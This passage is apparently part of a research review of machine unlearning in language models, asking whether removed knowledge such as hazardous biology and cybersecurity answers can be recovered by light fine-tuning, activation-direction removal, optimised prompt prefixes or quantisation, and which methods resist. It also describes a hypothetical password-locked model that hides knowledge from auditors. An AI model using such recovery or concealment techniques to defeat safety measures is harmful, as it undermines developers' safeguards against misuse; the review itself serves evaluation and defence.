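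Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, a recovery rate below 35% means an accuracy below 35%. The model that had never seen the birth years reached 31.2%, so the attack recovered little or nothing from the models unlearned with gradient difference or RIA.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts through superficial changes, which further training can easily reverse. If so, experiments that fine-tune a model on invented facts and then unlearn them, as the TOFU benchmark does with fictitious authors, will make unlearning look more thorough than it is for pretrained knowledge.

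Another explanation is that the facts are random, so the model may memorise each one separately. This could make them easier to delete, or it could stop retraining on some of them from recovering the rest, in which case the test would miss knowledge that was still there. Roger replied that the exact years of historical events seem almost as isolated. If isolation were the cause, recovery should have been lowest for the birth years, higher for the historical years, and higher again for WMDP and MMLU. But recovery was similar for the three pretrained datasets.

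The high recovery rate for RMU also counts against the idea that the test cannot work on random facts, as does a further experiment. Deeb and Roger taught Llama the birth years with the second half of its layers frozen, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. They then froze the first half and unlearned the facts by applying gradient difference to the second half. As in Kaleem's experiment with birth cities, the frozen layers were certain to keep the facts.

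A model might suppress all birth years at once, and retraining on a few could then lift the suppression for everyone. To discourage this, they used the birth years of other invented people as the retain set, so the model had to hide some people's birth years while still giving others'. Accuracy fell to 35% on the hidden birth years and was 82% on the retained ones. Retraining on some of the hidden birth years quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

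The attack can therefore recover random facts that gradient difference has only hidden. This makes it more plausible that recovery was low in the main experiment because gradient difference had removed the facts. However, hiding facts in later layers may be easier to undo than the changes gradient difference makes when it can alter every layer.

RIA differs because its training data depend on the correct answer. For a person born in 1965, with 1958, 1961 and 1994 as the wrong options, it trains the model on the three wrong years and leaves out 1965. If the person had been born in 1961, it would have trained on 1965 and left out 1961. The final weights therefore probably depend on the answer, in which case RIA doesn't meet Deeb and Roger's definition of removal. The low recovery rate for RIA may reflect a limit of the attack.

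None of these experiments separates the effect of fine-tuning from that of randomness. A direct test would mix invented birth years into the pretraining data and then unlearn them. If recovery were high, the difference would more likely come from how the model had learned the facts than from randomness.

### Knowledge the test can miss

Even an attack that works well on current unlearning methods can fail to recover knowledge that is easy to restore by other means. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, Stone and Jupp (2008) studied the same kind of linear network as before, but made it forget by multiplying all its weights *w*₀ by a factor *s* < 1. They proved that relearning some associations then makes the network worse at the others on average.

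Take a held-out association with input *x* and correct output *y*. After shrinking, the network gives *sy*, an error of (1 − *s*)*y*. Relearning the other associations adds (1 − *s*)*p* to this output, where *p* is the answer that the smallest weights fitting only those associations would give for *x*. The error becomes (1 − *s*)(*y* − *p*). If *y* is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the value of *p*, the expected squared error rises from (1 − *s*)²*y*² to

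$$(1-s)^2\,(y^2 + p^2)$$

Dividing every weight by *s* restores all the associations exactly, but an auditor who relied on the held-out test would conclude that the knowledge was gone.

Deeb and Roger acknowledge a similar weakness in their own test. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, such as a different layer, retraining on some facts might leave the others hidden. A method that makes fine-tuning harder could also be mistaken for one that removes knowledge. A low score on *V* therefore shows only that this attack failed, although a high score is strong evidence that knowledge survived, provided the facts are independent.

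### Could a clean hole refill?

One objection is that the test might be too strict. If someone could remove everything about Harry Potter from a model and leave the rest intact, what remained might still reflect what was missing, so that a little training on the books would restore it all. Fast recovery would then not prove that the knowledge had stayed in the model.

Roger doubted that this makes the test too strict. If the missing knowledge is that easy to infer from what unlearning left behind, a developer can hardly be confident that a malicious user, or the model itself, could not infer it too. Roger added that much depends on how the knowledge was removed. For example, if a developer replaced every fact with its opposite, an attacker could notice the pattern and reverse the answers.

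For independent facts, information theory makes the reply more precise. The attacker has both the weights *U*(θ) and the facts in *T*, and together these contain the following information about *V*:

$$I(U(\theta), T; V) = I(T;V) + I(U(\theta); V \mid T)$$

Independence makes the first term on the right zero. Anything the attacker recovers beyond guessing must then come from the second term, the information the weights add once *T* is known.

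The second term can be positive even when the weights contain no information about any single fact. Suppose a model has lost the birth years of two people but still encodes that they were born in the same year. Neither year is any easier to guess from the weights, so each fact on its own meets Deeb and Roger's definition of removal. But an attacker who learns one year also knows the other. If the gap left by unlearning helps an attacker recover missing facts in this way, it contains information that the held-out test should count.

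The objection is stronger against measures of relearning speed and against tests on connected facts. A reader could infer much about Harry Potter from other facts about the books or from general knowledge of boarding schools and fantasy novels. To find out whether such knowledge returns quickly because unlearning left something behind, researchers would have to give a retrained control the same fine-tuning.

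## How little data brings unlearned knowledge back?

Most studies that attack unlearned language models have no control model retrained without the unlearned data. Researchers instead use so few examples, or examples so different from the test questions, that the attack could hardly teach the model the answers.

### Related text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, introduced benign relearning, fine-tuning an unlearned model on harmless text that does not contain the answers. They trained Llama-2-7B on the Harry Potter books, made it unlearn them, then fine-tuned it on passages that never name Hermione Granger. When asked which character campaigns for house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily" and the relearned model answered "Hermione Granger". In a similar test on TOFU's fictitious authors, a model recalled book titles that were missing from the fine-tuning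 text. In both tests, the missing names came back more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often after longer unlearning.

They also tried public articles as relearning data. They had Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity, then trained the models on general text about the subjects of 15 test questions. A language model graded answers to 70 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The average grade was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent and 6.2 after relearning. In a published example, the unlearned model wrote garbled text, so part of the rise may come from restored fluency.

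Hu and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment with lists of first names. They taught Llama-2-7B lists in which "Anthony" was followed by "Mark" one, three, five or seven times. They unlearned the male names until the model no longer produced the pair, then fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". After seven steps of fine-tuning, the pair returned in at most 8% of tests, however often it had occurred in the original lists. After 17 steps, it returned in 100% of tests if it had occurred seven times, 97% if five, 23% if three, and never if once. The fine-tuning text never contained "Mark", so the link between the names must have come from the model.

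### Five or ten examples

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* measured recovery on WMDP's 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The original Zephyr-7B answered 64.4% of them correctly. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two unlearning methods and for ordinary refusal training, which teaches a model to decline such questions.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
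|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set texts | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning on ten general biology texts | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Removing one direction from each layer's activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Adding an optimised prefix to the prompt | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting 0.9% to 2.4% of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |

With ten general biology texts, the RMU model answered about 400 more questions correctly. A thousand such texts restored the original accuracy in all three models. RMU was easier to reverse than refusal training, even though RMU is meant to remove knowledge and refusal training only teaches a model to withhold it.

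In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The original model scored 70% on a set of biology questions, and the best version of each unlearned model scored between 24% and 32%. The strongest of five prompt attacks raised these scores to between 27% and 39%. The strongest of six attacks on the weights or activations raised seven of the eight to between 57% and 71%. Che, Casper and colleagues also report that 16 steps of fine-tuning are enough to undo the leading methods.

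The exception, a method called TAR, reached only 36%, but that model was barely fluent, scoring 0.12 on a conversation test where the original model scored 0.78. Representation rerouting, the method behind circuit breakers, best balanced forgetting with general ability, yet its score rose from 26% to 66%.

Some of this gain may be new learning. The strongest fine-tuning attacks used biology papers from WMDP's forget or retain collections, and the forget collection includes the papers used to write the questions. The ten general biology texts are better evidence of recovery because they come from a collection that excludes those papers.

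### No training at all

Removing a direction from a model's activations needs no fine-tuning. *An Adversarial Perspective* compared the average activations of the original and unlearned models on hazardous questions, then removed the difference between them at each layer while the unlearned model ran. This brought the RMU model to 64.7%, slightly above the original model. The main version of the attack uses the original model to find the directions. But it removes the same directions for every question, so they can hardly supply the individual answers, which must still be in the unlearned model's weights.

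The prompt prefix, made from only six questions, raised the RMU model's accuracy to 53.9%. When the model wrote its own answers instead of choosing among four options, they were often wrong and overconfident. Hu and colleagues similarly found that relearning restored an RMU model's multiple-choice answers but not its sentence completions. A recovered test score can therefore overstate how much a model would help in practice.

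Other results suggest that knowledge returns only with training. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) put Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, through 100 rounds of unlearning by gradient ascent. They measured accuracy on the forget set, which consisted of computer code and abstracts of scientific papers.

| Yi-6B | Forget-set accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 78.90 |
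| After unlearning | 0.00 |
| With 4-bit quantisation | 0.00 |
| With five forget-set examples in the prompt | 0.01 |
| With paraphrased prompts | 0.03 |
| With a jailbreak | 0.03 |
| After fine-tuning on the forget set | 78.21 |

This model had lost much more than the forget set. At a slightly lower learning rate, the same treatment cut accuracy from 65.5% to 6.2% on retained text and from 39.6% to zero on school mathematics problems. A model in that state can make little use of a better prompt. The failed attacks are therefore weak evidence about models that still work normally, such as the RMU model above.

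The same caution applies to quantisation, which rounds a model's weights to a few levels. Xu and colleagues cite *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which reported that rounding alone can restore forgotten behaviour. If unlearning moves most weights by much less than the gap between two levels, most will round to the same values as the originals. The others move a whole level, so even a small edit may survive. In the collapsed Yi-6B model, rounding left the damage in place. The measured drift of its average activations from the original model's was 31.7 before rounding and 32.2 after. Both reports can be right, because a hundred rounds of gradient ascent may change a model far more than rounding can hide.

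### Why unrelated text works in some studies and fails in others

The review *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) repeated the claim that fine-tuning on a little benign, unrelated data can bring hazardous knowledge back, citing Hu and colleagues and *An Adversarial Perspective*. But the main relearning text in Hu and colleagues' study covered the same subjects as the questions, and the ten "unrelated" examples in *An Adversarial Perspective* were about general biology.

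In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used variants of RMU to unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity together from Zephyr-7B. One variant, representational addition, trains the model to add a fixed vector to its activations on forget-set text and to leave its activations on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, unchanged. They then fine-tuned the model on 5 to 1,000 texts. A small number of texts from the forget set or the same field restored the knowledge, but WikiText did not.

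Text from one hazardous field could partly restore knowledge of the other. When the added vector was random, five cybersecurity texts raised accuracy on the biology questions from 26.8% to 58.1%, compared with 63.9% in the original model. Five biology texts had a smaller effect, raising accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 25.3% to 33.6%, compared with 43.3% in the original model.

These results make sense if recovery depends on whether unlearning changed how the model processes the fine-tuning text. Cybersecurity and biology share little subject matter, but both triggered the added vector, so training on either could weaken it. The model already processed WikiText, the retain set, almost as the original did, so fine-tuning on it had little to correct. Similarly, training the autoencoders left the target's column unchanged when the target was absent from the inputs.

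The explanation also fits the ten general biology texts. That RMU model's retain set was WikiText, so nothing in the training protected general biology, and RMU probably scrambled some of it along with the hazardous material. Che and colleagues also used WikiText as the retain set. Across their models, the pattern of success for fine-tuning on WikiText was more like the pattern for simple prompt attacks than the pattern for fine-tuning on biology papers.

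In the collapsed Yi-6B model, by contrast, unlearning had damaged the processing of nearly all text, so fine-tuning on unrelated data should help. It did, though slowly. Xu and colleagues varied the amount of fine-tuning data as a share of the forget set's size and measured accuracy on the forget set in per cent.

| Amount of data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
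| 10% | 67.28 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 75.77 | 11.24 | 6.48 |
| 60% | 77.13 | 45.24 | 38.83 |
| 100% | 79.20 | 75.86 | 65.66 |

It took about ten times as much unrelated text as forget-set text to reach a similar accuracy. Hu and colleagues found a similar ranking with the list of names. The forgotten pair returned in every test after training on English text that ended in "Anthony", in 20% of tests after training on female names, and in 9% after training on gibberish.

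### Reading these results without a control

Ten texts on general biology cannot teach a model the answers to 400 questions about hazardous biology, so the RMU model must have kept most of what it needed to answer them. It may have kept the hazardous facts themselves, or it may have been able to work out the answers from ordinary biology that RMU had also suppressed.

A retrained control would separate the two. Suppose a model trained without the hazardous papers scored 45%. The rise from 29.9% to 45% could then be ordinary biology coming back, and only the remaining 16.6 points would be evidence of knowledge that unlearning should have removed. The real figure is unknown. The distinction matters for a claim about what the weights contain, but it hardly matters to a developer worried about misuse, because the ability has returned either way.

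Fine-tuning on the forget set is weaker evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning. In some of Xu and colleagues' experiments, forget-set accuracy after relearning reached 83.8%, above the original 78.9%, so the model had clearly learned something from the attack. Even the 65.66% reached with unrelated text is hard to interpret. Any competent language model can predict many of the words in an abstract or a piece of code, so some of that score may reflect general language ability.

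The school mathematics problems give stronger evidence. After the model trained on the forgotten abstracts and code, its accuracy on these problems rose from zero to 39.9%, compared with 39.6% before unlearning. That training is unlikely to have taught arithmetic reasoning from scratch to almost exactly the original level, so most of the ability must have survived unlearning.

A failed attack can also be misleading. At the highest learning rate, Yi-6B scored only 2.1% on the forget set even after being fine-tuned on it. A model that cannot reproduce text it has just trained on is too damaged for the test to show what it still stores.

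### One shared change as an explanation

Compressed sensing suggests why so few examples can be enough, though this explanation is only a hypothesis. Unlearning may hide all the facts through one shared change to the weights, as in the variant of the linear network described earlier, or through a handful of such changes. An attacker would then have to find and undo only those changes.

Let θ₀ be the original weights, and let unlearning move them a distance *c* along a direction *u*. If the original weights were close to the best ones for a text *i*, the loss on that text is roughly

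$$L_i(\theta_0 + c\,u) \approx L_i(\theta_0) + \tfrac12\,h_i\,c^2$$

where *h_i* measures how much movement along *u* harms the model's predictions of text *i*. The slope along *u* is *h_i c*, so fine-tuning on the text shrinks *c* by a fixed fraction at each step. If each step removes 30% of what is left, 15 steps leave less than 1%. Five texts, each used three times, provide 15 steps. For a text that removes only 3% per step, 15 steps leave 63%, and it takes about 150 to get down to 1%. A text with *h_i* = 0 does nothing.

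Sparse recovery extends this to several changes in unknown directions. Identifying *k* changes among *m* candidates takes on the order of *k* ln(*m*/*k*) measurements. With *k* = 10 and as many candidates as a model has weights, say 7 billion, that is about 200 measurements. Five texts of 500 tokens each provide more than that, with 2,500 next-token predictions. If unlearning had instead made 1,000 changes, identifying them would take about 16,000 measurements, far more than five texts provide. The comparison is loose, since neighbouring predictions are not independent measurements and fine-tuning is not ℓ1 minimisation.

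If the hypothesis is right, the number of examples needed should not grow with the number of forgotten facts. Examples from one field should restore knowledge of another that the same change suppressed, and text that the change does not affect should not restore knowledge. Dang and colleagues' results with the random vector fit the last two predictions, but they did not test the first. Removing the direction that separated the unlearned model from the original on cybersecurity questions also restored biology accuracy to 63.0%. Removing the corresponding direction for biology questions restored cybersecurity accuracy to 41.2%.

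However, RMU and its variants push all forget-set text towards or along one vector by design, so a shared direction is expected. NPO has no such vector, and it was harder to reverse than RMU in every row of the first table above, whether the attack removed a direction or fine-tuned on a few texts. This supports the hypothesis, but two methods are too few to establish a pattern. Hu and colleagues also found models particularly easy to restore when unlearning had trained only a small low-rank adapter, which confines each weight matrix's change to a limited number of directions.

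Even when a single direction hides the knowledge, fine-tuning on a few examples does not always restore it. Dang and colleagues replaced the random vector with one associated with either truthful answers or positive sentiment. Removing one direction per layer still restored biology accuracy, to 62.8% with the truthfulness vector and 63.8% with the sentiment vector. But fine-tuning on five biology texts left it at 25.3% and 29.1%, respectively, and fine-tuning on five cybersecurity texts left it at 34.3% and 27.6%. In the truthfulness version, fine-tuning on the biology texts also lowered general knowledge accuracy from 54.9% to 47.4%, so the training had evidently changed the weights in some other way.

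The experiment with names is harder to interpret. A single shared change should bring back rare pairs as readily as common ones, but the pair that had occurred only once never came back. The original model may not have learned that pair well enough to produce it in the test lists, in which case there was nothing to recover.

Che and colleagues report a low-dimensional pattern in how well attacks work across models, not in the models' weights. Three components explain 89% of the variation in the success of their 11 attacks, so models that resist one attack tend to resist similar ones.

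A direct test would be to subtract the original weights from the unlearned weights and check whether a few directions account for most of the knowledge loss. The next step would be to check whether relearning moves the weights back along those directions, as it did in the two-layer networks that learned logical formulas. Measuring activations alone is not enough, because a change spread over many weights can still push one layer's activations in a single direction.

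## Has any method made knowledge unrecoverable?

Nobody has shown that editing a trained language model can make knowledge impossible to recover by any method. A few methods withstand attacks that undo RMU within a few steps, and some models resist because they never learned the material. These results hold only for the attacks tested, so the size of the attack matters as much as the score.

### Leaving the material out of training

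O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological weapons. A keyword filter flagged documents containing at least two suspect terms. The strong version of the filter removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In the weaker version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones.

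They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens from the WMDP forget collection for about 10,000 steps. This attack was larger than any in the earlier studies they compared, though it took only about 17 hours on two GPUs. The filtered models resisted better than models protected by circuit breakers in every test but one, an attack on the activations with multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning on WikiText did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, but it quickly undid the circuit breakers.

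If the filter removed all the relevant training data, the weights contain nothing to recover, and any gain comes from the text used in the attack or from inference. When the filtered models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, perhaps by exploiting the format. On the original WMDP biology questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%.

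O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology. But they trained their models only until the unfiltered one reached about 50% on WMDP's biology questions. A stronger model might infer more of the missing facts from the remaining text, as the model in *Connecting the Dots* inferred a city's identity from distances.

A filtered model can also use facts supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breakers made them fail even when the prompt contained the answer, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with an abstract in the prompt. Training on deliberately false biology also failed as a defence, and often raised the filtered models' scores.

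Filtering and gradient routing both require developers to decide before training what a model should not know. Gradient routing still lets the model train on text about those topics, which developers label, but it steers what the model learns from that text into a chosen set of parameters that they can later delete.

### Distilling into a fresh network

Distillation, which trains a new network to imitate an old one, made unlearned knowledge hard to recover in the two-layer networks that learned logical formulas. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested it on language models.

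The main experiment uses a teacher model that never trained on the forget set's subject and two student models that learn to imitate it. One student starts from the weights of a model that knows the subject, and the other starts from random weights. Both end up with almost exactly the teacher's output probabilities. When the researchers fine-tune both students on the subject, the first relearns it quickly, while the second relearns it about as slowly as the teacher.

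A student network that starts from random weights and learns from a teacher's outputs never stores the knowledge, provided that those outputs do not reveal it. An unlearned teacher may be less safe than one that never learned the subject. If unlearning has made the true answer unusually improbable, a student that matches the teacher on those questions could reproduce that low probability, which could help someone identify the answer.

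O'Brien and colleagues note that this study used models of at most 500 million parameters and fine-tuned them for at most 500 steps, a twentieth of the number in their own attack. Distillation also loses much of the saving that makes unlearning attractive, because the student needs extensive training. It adds less training for developers who already distil large models into cheaper ones.

### Teaching a model to answer "No idea"

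JensUn edits an existing model, and one run on a 3-billion-parameter model takes about 15 minutes on two GPUs. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, train the model to answer "No idea" to forget-set questions and to keep its original output probabilities on the retain set. Both parts of the loss use the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two probability distributions:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

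Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a more common measure of how much two distributions differ. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, JSD is bounded. Its gradient is also small at the start, when the target word is unlikely. If the model gives the target word probability *q*, the gradient on its word scores has total size 2(1 − *q*) with the KL divergence and *q*(1 − *q*) ln((1 + *q*)/*q*) with JSD. At *q* = 0.001 these are about 2 and 0.007, so the first steps of JensUn barely disturb the rest of the model.

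Singh and colleagues tested it on 100 questions about five little-known historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars. They counted a question as forgotten only if the model failed on all 15 paraphrases, both when asked alone and when asked after three other questions with their answers. In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on these questions fell from 76% to zero. Accuracy on retained questions fell from 60.1% to 56.0%, and on MMLU from 59.6% to 57.7%.

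They then fine-tuned the unlearned models for 600 steps, either on 200 unrelated facts or on the retain set. The table shows percentage accuracy on the forgotten questions.

| Method | Unlearning steps | Before the attack | After unrelated facts | After the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 400 | 1 | 48 | 53 |
| RMU | 400 | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| JensUn | 200 | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn | 400 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

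After the shorter JensUn run, fine-tuning on the retain set brought back nearly a quarter of the answers, even though JensUn should have left little to correct on that set. The longer run either removed more of the knowledge or made it harder to retrieve. Rounding this model's weights to 8 or 4 bits did not bring the answers back.

Testing on held-out facts gives better evidence. Singh and colleagues retrained the unlearned model on two of the five topics and asked it the 60 questions on the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. At its average accuracy, the original model would have answered about 46 correctly. A separate test used the 20 questions about Salem, with 1,000 steps of retraining on some of them. Retraining on 2 questions brought back 0 of the other 18, retraining on 5 brought back 1 of the other 15, and retraining on 10 brought back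 1 of the other 10.

Recovering 9 of 60 answers is a far lower rate than Deeb and Roger found for pretrained knowledge. With so few questions, though, the result is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 26%. Some of the nine may also be lucky guesses, because one correct answer to any version of a question counted as recovery.

JensUn's objective rewards refusal and does not specifically target the stored link between a question and its answer. The retain set covers similar historical topics, so the model has to learn which topics to refuse, and it may learn a separate trigger for each. If it does, relearning two topics would leave the other three hidden, a weakness of the held-out test that Deeb and Roger acknowledge. Singh and colleagues argue that JensUn changes the original model less than other losses do, whereas the image classifiers that resisted recovery best had moved furthest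 from their original weights.

JensUn was less thorough on public figures, who appear much more often in a model's training data. After Phi-3-mini had unlearned 10 of them, it still answered 6.1% of direct questions and 16.3% of fill-in-the-blank questions. With 20 people and the same settings, these rates rose to 16.9% and 20.4%.

### Changing the minor components

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* looks for the reason that most edits are so easy to reverse. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a model's activations vary most. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes activations along a few of these dominant directions, and relearning often reverses more than 90% of the change. Changes along the minor components, where activations vary little, last longer. A linear approximation of training gives the recovered fraction along component *k*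 as

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where σ_k² is the variance along that component, *T* is the number of relearning steps and *c* is a constant. A component with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as many steps to restore.

Minor component unlearning (MCU) computes the unlearning loss after removing the direction of the average activation and the dominant components from the activations. It can be added to MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of a model's MLP layers away from their original directions. Collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR) instead removes dominant directions from the gradients.

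The researchers used Deeb and Roger's attack on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows held-out accuracy (%) after the attack, except for the original model, which they did not attack. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 58.8 | 51.5 |
| with MCU | 52.0 | 57.5 | 49.5 |
| with CIR | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
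| with CIR and MCU | 31.6 | 26.4 | 30.9 |

MCU alone helps little, and CIR accounts for most of the improvement. The combination brings held-out accuracy close to chance and lowers the MMLU score by at most 1.3 points. Dominant directions seem to matter, because removing the same number of random directions left accuracy on cybersecurity at 37.6%.

By the formula above, this method makes fine-tuning slower. According to the paper, the relearning gradients along minor components also average out over a batch, so even unlimited steps might not restore those components. That would explain why the attack fails, but it would not show that the answers are gone, because someone with the exact weights can amplify a faint signal, as tree probes did with the shrunken feature in the small autoencoders. The paper leaves jailbreaks and quantisation to future work.

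### A high benchmark score that relearning undoes

Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, train a model to be uncertain about forgotten text, and stop once it is uncertain enough. Their forgetting loss is

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac1N\sum_t \max\bigl(0,\; 0.7\ln V - H(p_t)\bigr)$$

where *V* is the size of the vocabulary and *H*(*p_t*) is the entropy of the model's prediction for word *t*. The loss for a word is zero once its entropy reaches 70% of the maximum. Before each forgetting step, the method repairs damage on the retain set. A penalty rises whenever that damage exceeds a set limit and falls only slowly afterwards.

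On TOFU, a 1-billion-parameter model treated with BLADE had a combined score of 0.80 to 0.81, compared with 0.66 to 0.68 for the retrained control. General performance was almost the same. The BLADE model scored higher because the benchmark score rises as the probability of the forgotten answers falls, even below the control's level. The control gave these answers an average probability of 0.12 to 0.17, and the BLADE model gave them at most 0.015. The BLADE model sometimes produces gibberish when asked about a forgotten author, which could reveal whom the developer had deleted.

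After one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set, BLADE's combined score fell by an average of 69%, compared with 61% for PDU, its closest competitor on the benchmark. The fine-tuning data contained the answers, so part of this drop comes from the fine-tuning teaching the answers again. The experiment used only one random seed.

BLADE leaves the original weights frozen and trains only low-rank adapters, so switching off the adapters restores the original model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues count this as an advantage. It also gives an attacker who receives the adapters as a separate file a simpler way to recover the knowledge. Merging the adapters into the weights would prevent this, but each weight matrix would still have changed in at most 8 or 16 directions, depending on the experiment.

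### Telling resistance from collapse

An attack may also fail because unlearning has broken the model. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, look for this by measuring how unlearning changes a model's sensitivity to three kinds of text: the forget set, closely related text that the model should keep, and general text from WikiText. For a collection *C*, the sensitivity of weight *i* is its average squared gradient:

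$$F_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2$$

The shift is the relative change in the whole list of these values. A large shift on general text suggests that unlearning has damaged the model far beyond its target.

Researchers used 12 methods to unlearn WMDP's hazardous knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B, then attacked 11 of the resulting models by fine-tuning each on 50 documents from the forget set for five epochs. With a batch size of four, that is about 65 steps if each document is one example.

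| Methods | Shift on forget set (%) | Shift on general text (%) | Accuracy regained (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | 0.03 to 0.08 | 0.2 to 0.9 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6.1 to 7.6 | 0.2 to 2.2 | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 2.8 to 14.2 | 11.4 to 15.3 | 0.0 to 1.2 |

ATU, RSV and Obliviate barely changed the model or its answers, so there was nothing to regain. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and LoKU+FILA raised perplexity on general text at least a hundredfold. A ranking by how little accuracy was regained would put both groups ahead of all the others. Collapse also does not prove that the knowledge is gone, because the collapsed Yi-6B model regained nearly all its accuracy after more extensive fine-tuning.

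JensUn, the filtered models, and the combination of CIR and MCU all keep general ability close to the original model's, so a general loss of ability does not explain their resistance to recovery. Unlearning can still damage knowledge of neighbouring subjects. RMU caused a relative drop in accuracy of 48% on hazardous questions and 28% on related questions about virology, college biology and computer security. Ataee and Triantafillou stress that their measure cannot show whether knowledge is gone. A method's effect can also differ between models. For example, RMU barely changed Qwen3-32B.

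### What unlearning can achieve without the retained data

JensUn, MCU and BLADE all train on retained data, which a developer may no longer have. Plain gradient ascent doesn't use retained data. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove that a procedure given only the model and the forget set cannot always match retraining.

Suppose a learner stores the smallest positive example it has seen. One dataset has positive examples at 3 and 5, another at 3 and 9, and both produce the model "3". If someone asks to delete the 3, retraining would give 5 for the first dataset and 9 for the second. The unlearning procedure receives the same model and request in both cases, so it must give the same output or distribution of outputs.

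With *N* such datasets, a single distribution has to cover *N* different targets, so it gives at least one of them a probability of no more than 1/*N*. If outputs must also be useful, the Rényi divergence between unlearning and retraining is therefore at least about ln *N*.

A learner can avoid this by storing more. Radić and colleagues show that for *n* examples from *N* possible values, the ordinary threshold learner stores about log(*N*/*n*) bits about its data. A learner that supports deleting up to *m* examples needs on the order of *m* log(*N*/*n*) bits. With a million possible values, 1,000 examples and up to 100 deletions, the ordinary learner stores about 10 bits and the one that supports deletion needs roughly 1,000.

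The theorem concerns matching a retrained model, which is a stronger requirement than removing a fact. A procedure that ignored its input and always returned the same number would reveal nothing about the deleted example, but it would be useless. The theorem also implies that a model designed to allow such deletions must store more of its training data. This is a problem for recoverability, because an attacker could try to extract that data before any deletion.

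### A model with a password

Roger has argued that a model could resist every known fine-tuning attack and still hold knowledge that anyone with a secret key could retrieve. A developer could encrypt the answers, store the encrypted text in the weights, and build the network to decrypt it only when a prompt contains the key. Without the key, the model would appear ignorant. Fine-tuning on half of the facts would not reveal the other half, because a good cipher stays secure even when an attacker knows some of the messages. Gradient descent would not help find the key, since a nearly correct key works no better than a random one. Trying every key would be impractical too, since a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values.

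Let *Y* be the answers, *K* the key and θ the weights. If the weights and the key together determine the answers, then

$$I(\theta; Y) \ge H(Y) - H(K)$$

because learning the key can add at most *H*(*K*) bits. Ten thousand facts at 13.3 bits each come to 133,000 bits, so with a 128-bit key almost all of the information is in the weights, although no practical reader can use it without the key. If the key is random and as long as the answers, the weights alone can contain no information about them at all. Such a model would meet Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, and the key holder could still recover every fact.

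The cipher argument shows that resistance to fine-tuning cannot establish removal on its own. It is not evidence that JensUn or MCU hides knowledge this way, because nothing in ordinary unlearning should produce a cipher. Weaker versions of the problem do occur, as when a jailbreak gets an RMU model to give an answer that probes could not find. The argument matters most when whoever carried out the unlearning might want to keep access to the knowledge. A password cannot unlock facts that never entered the model, but an auditor who relies on this has to trust the developer's account of the training data.

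## What test would justify saying the knowledge is gone?

A model that still had the knowledge but revealed it only when given a password would withstand every known fine-tuning attack, so failed attacks cannot show that the knowledge is gone. Developers can instead try to prove something about the procedure that produced the model.

### What a certificate guarantees

Retraining from scratch achieves exact unlearning by definition. Xue and colleagues describe a method that needs less computation, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer divides the data into shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. This suits requests to delete one person's file, but removing a fact that appears in documents across all the shards would require retraining every model.

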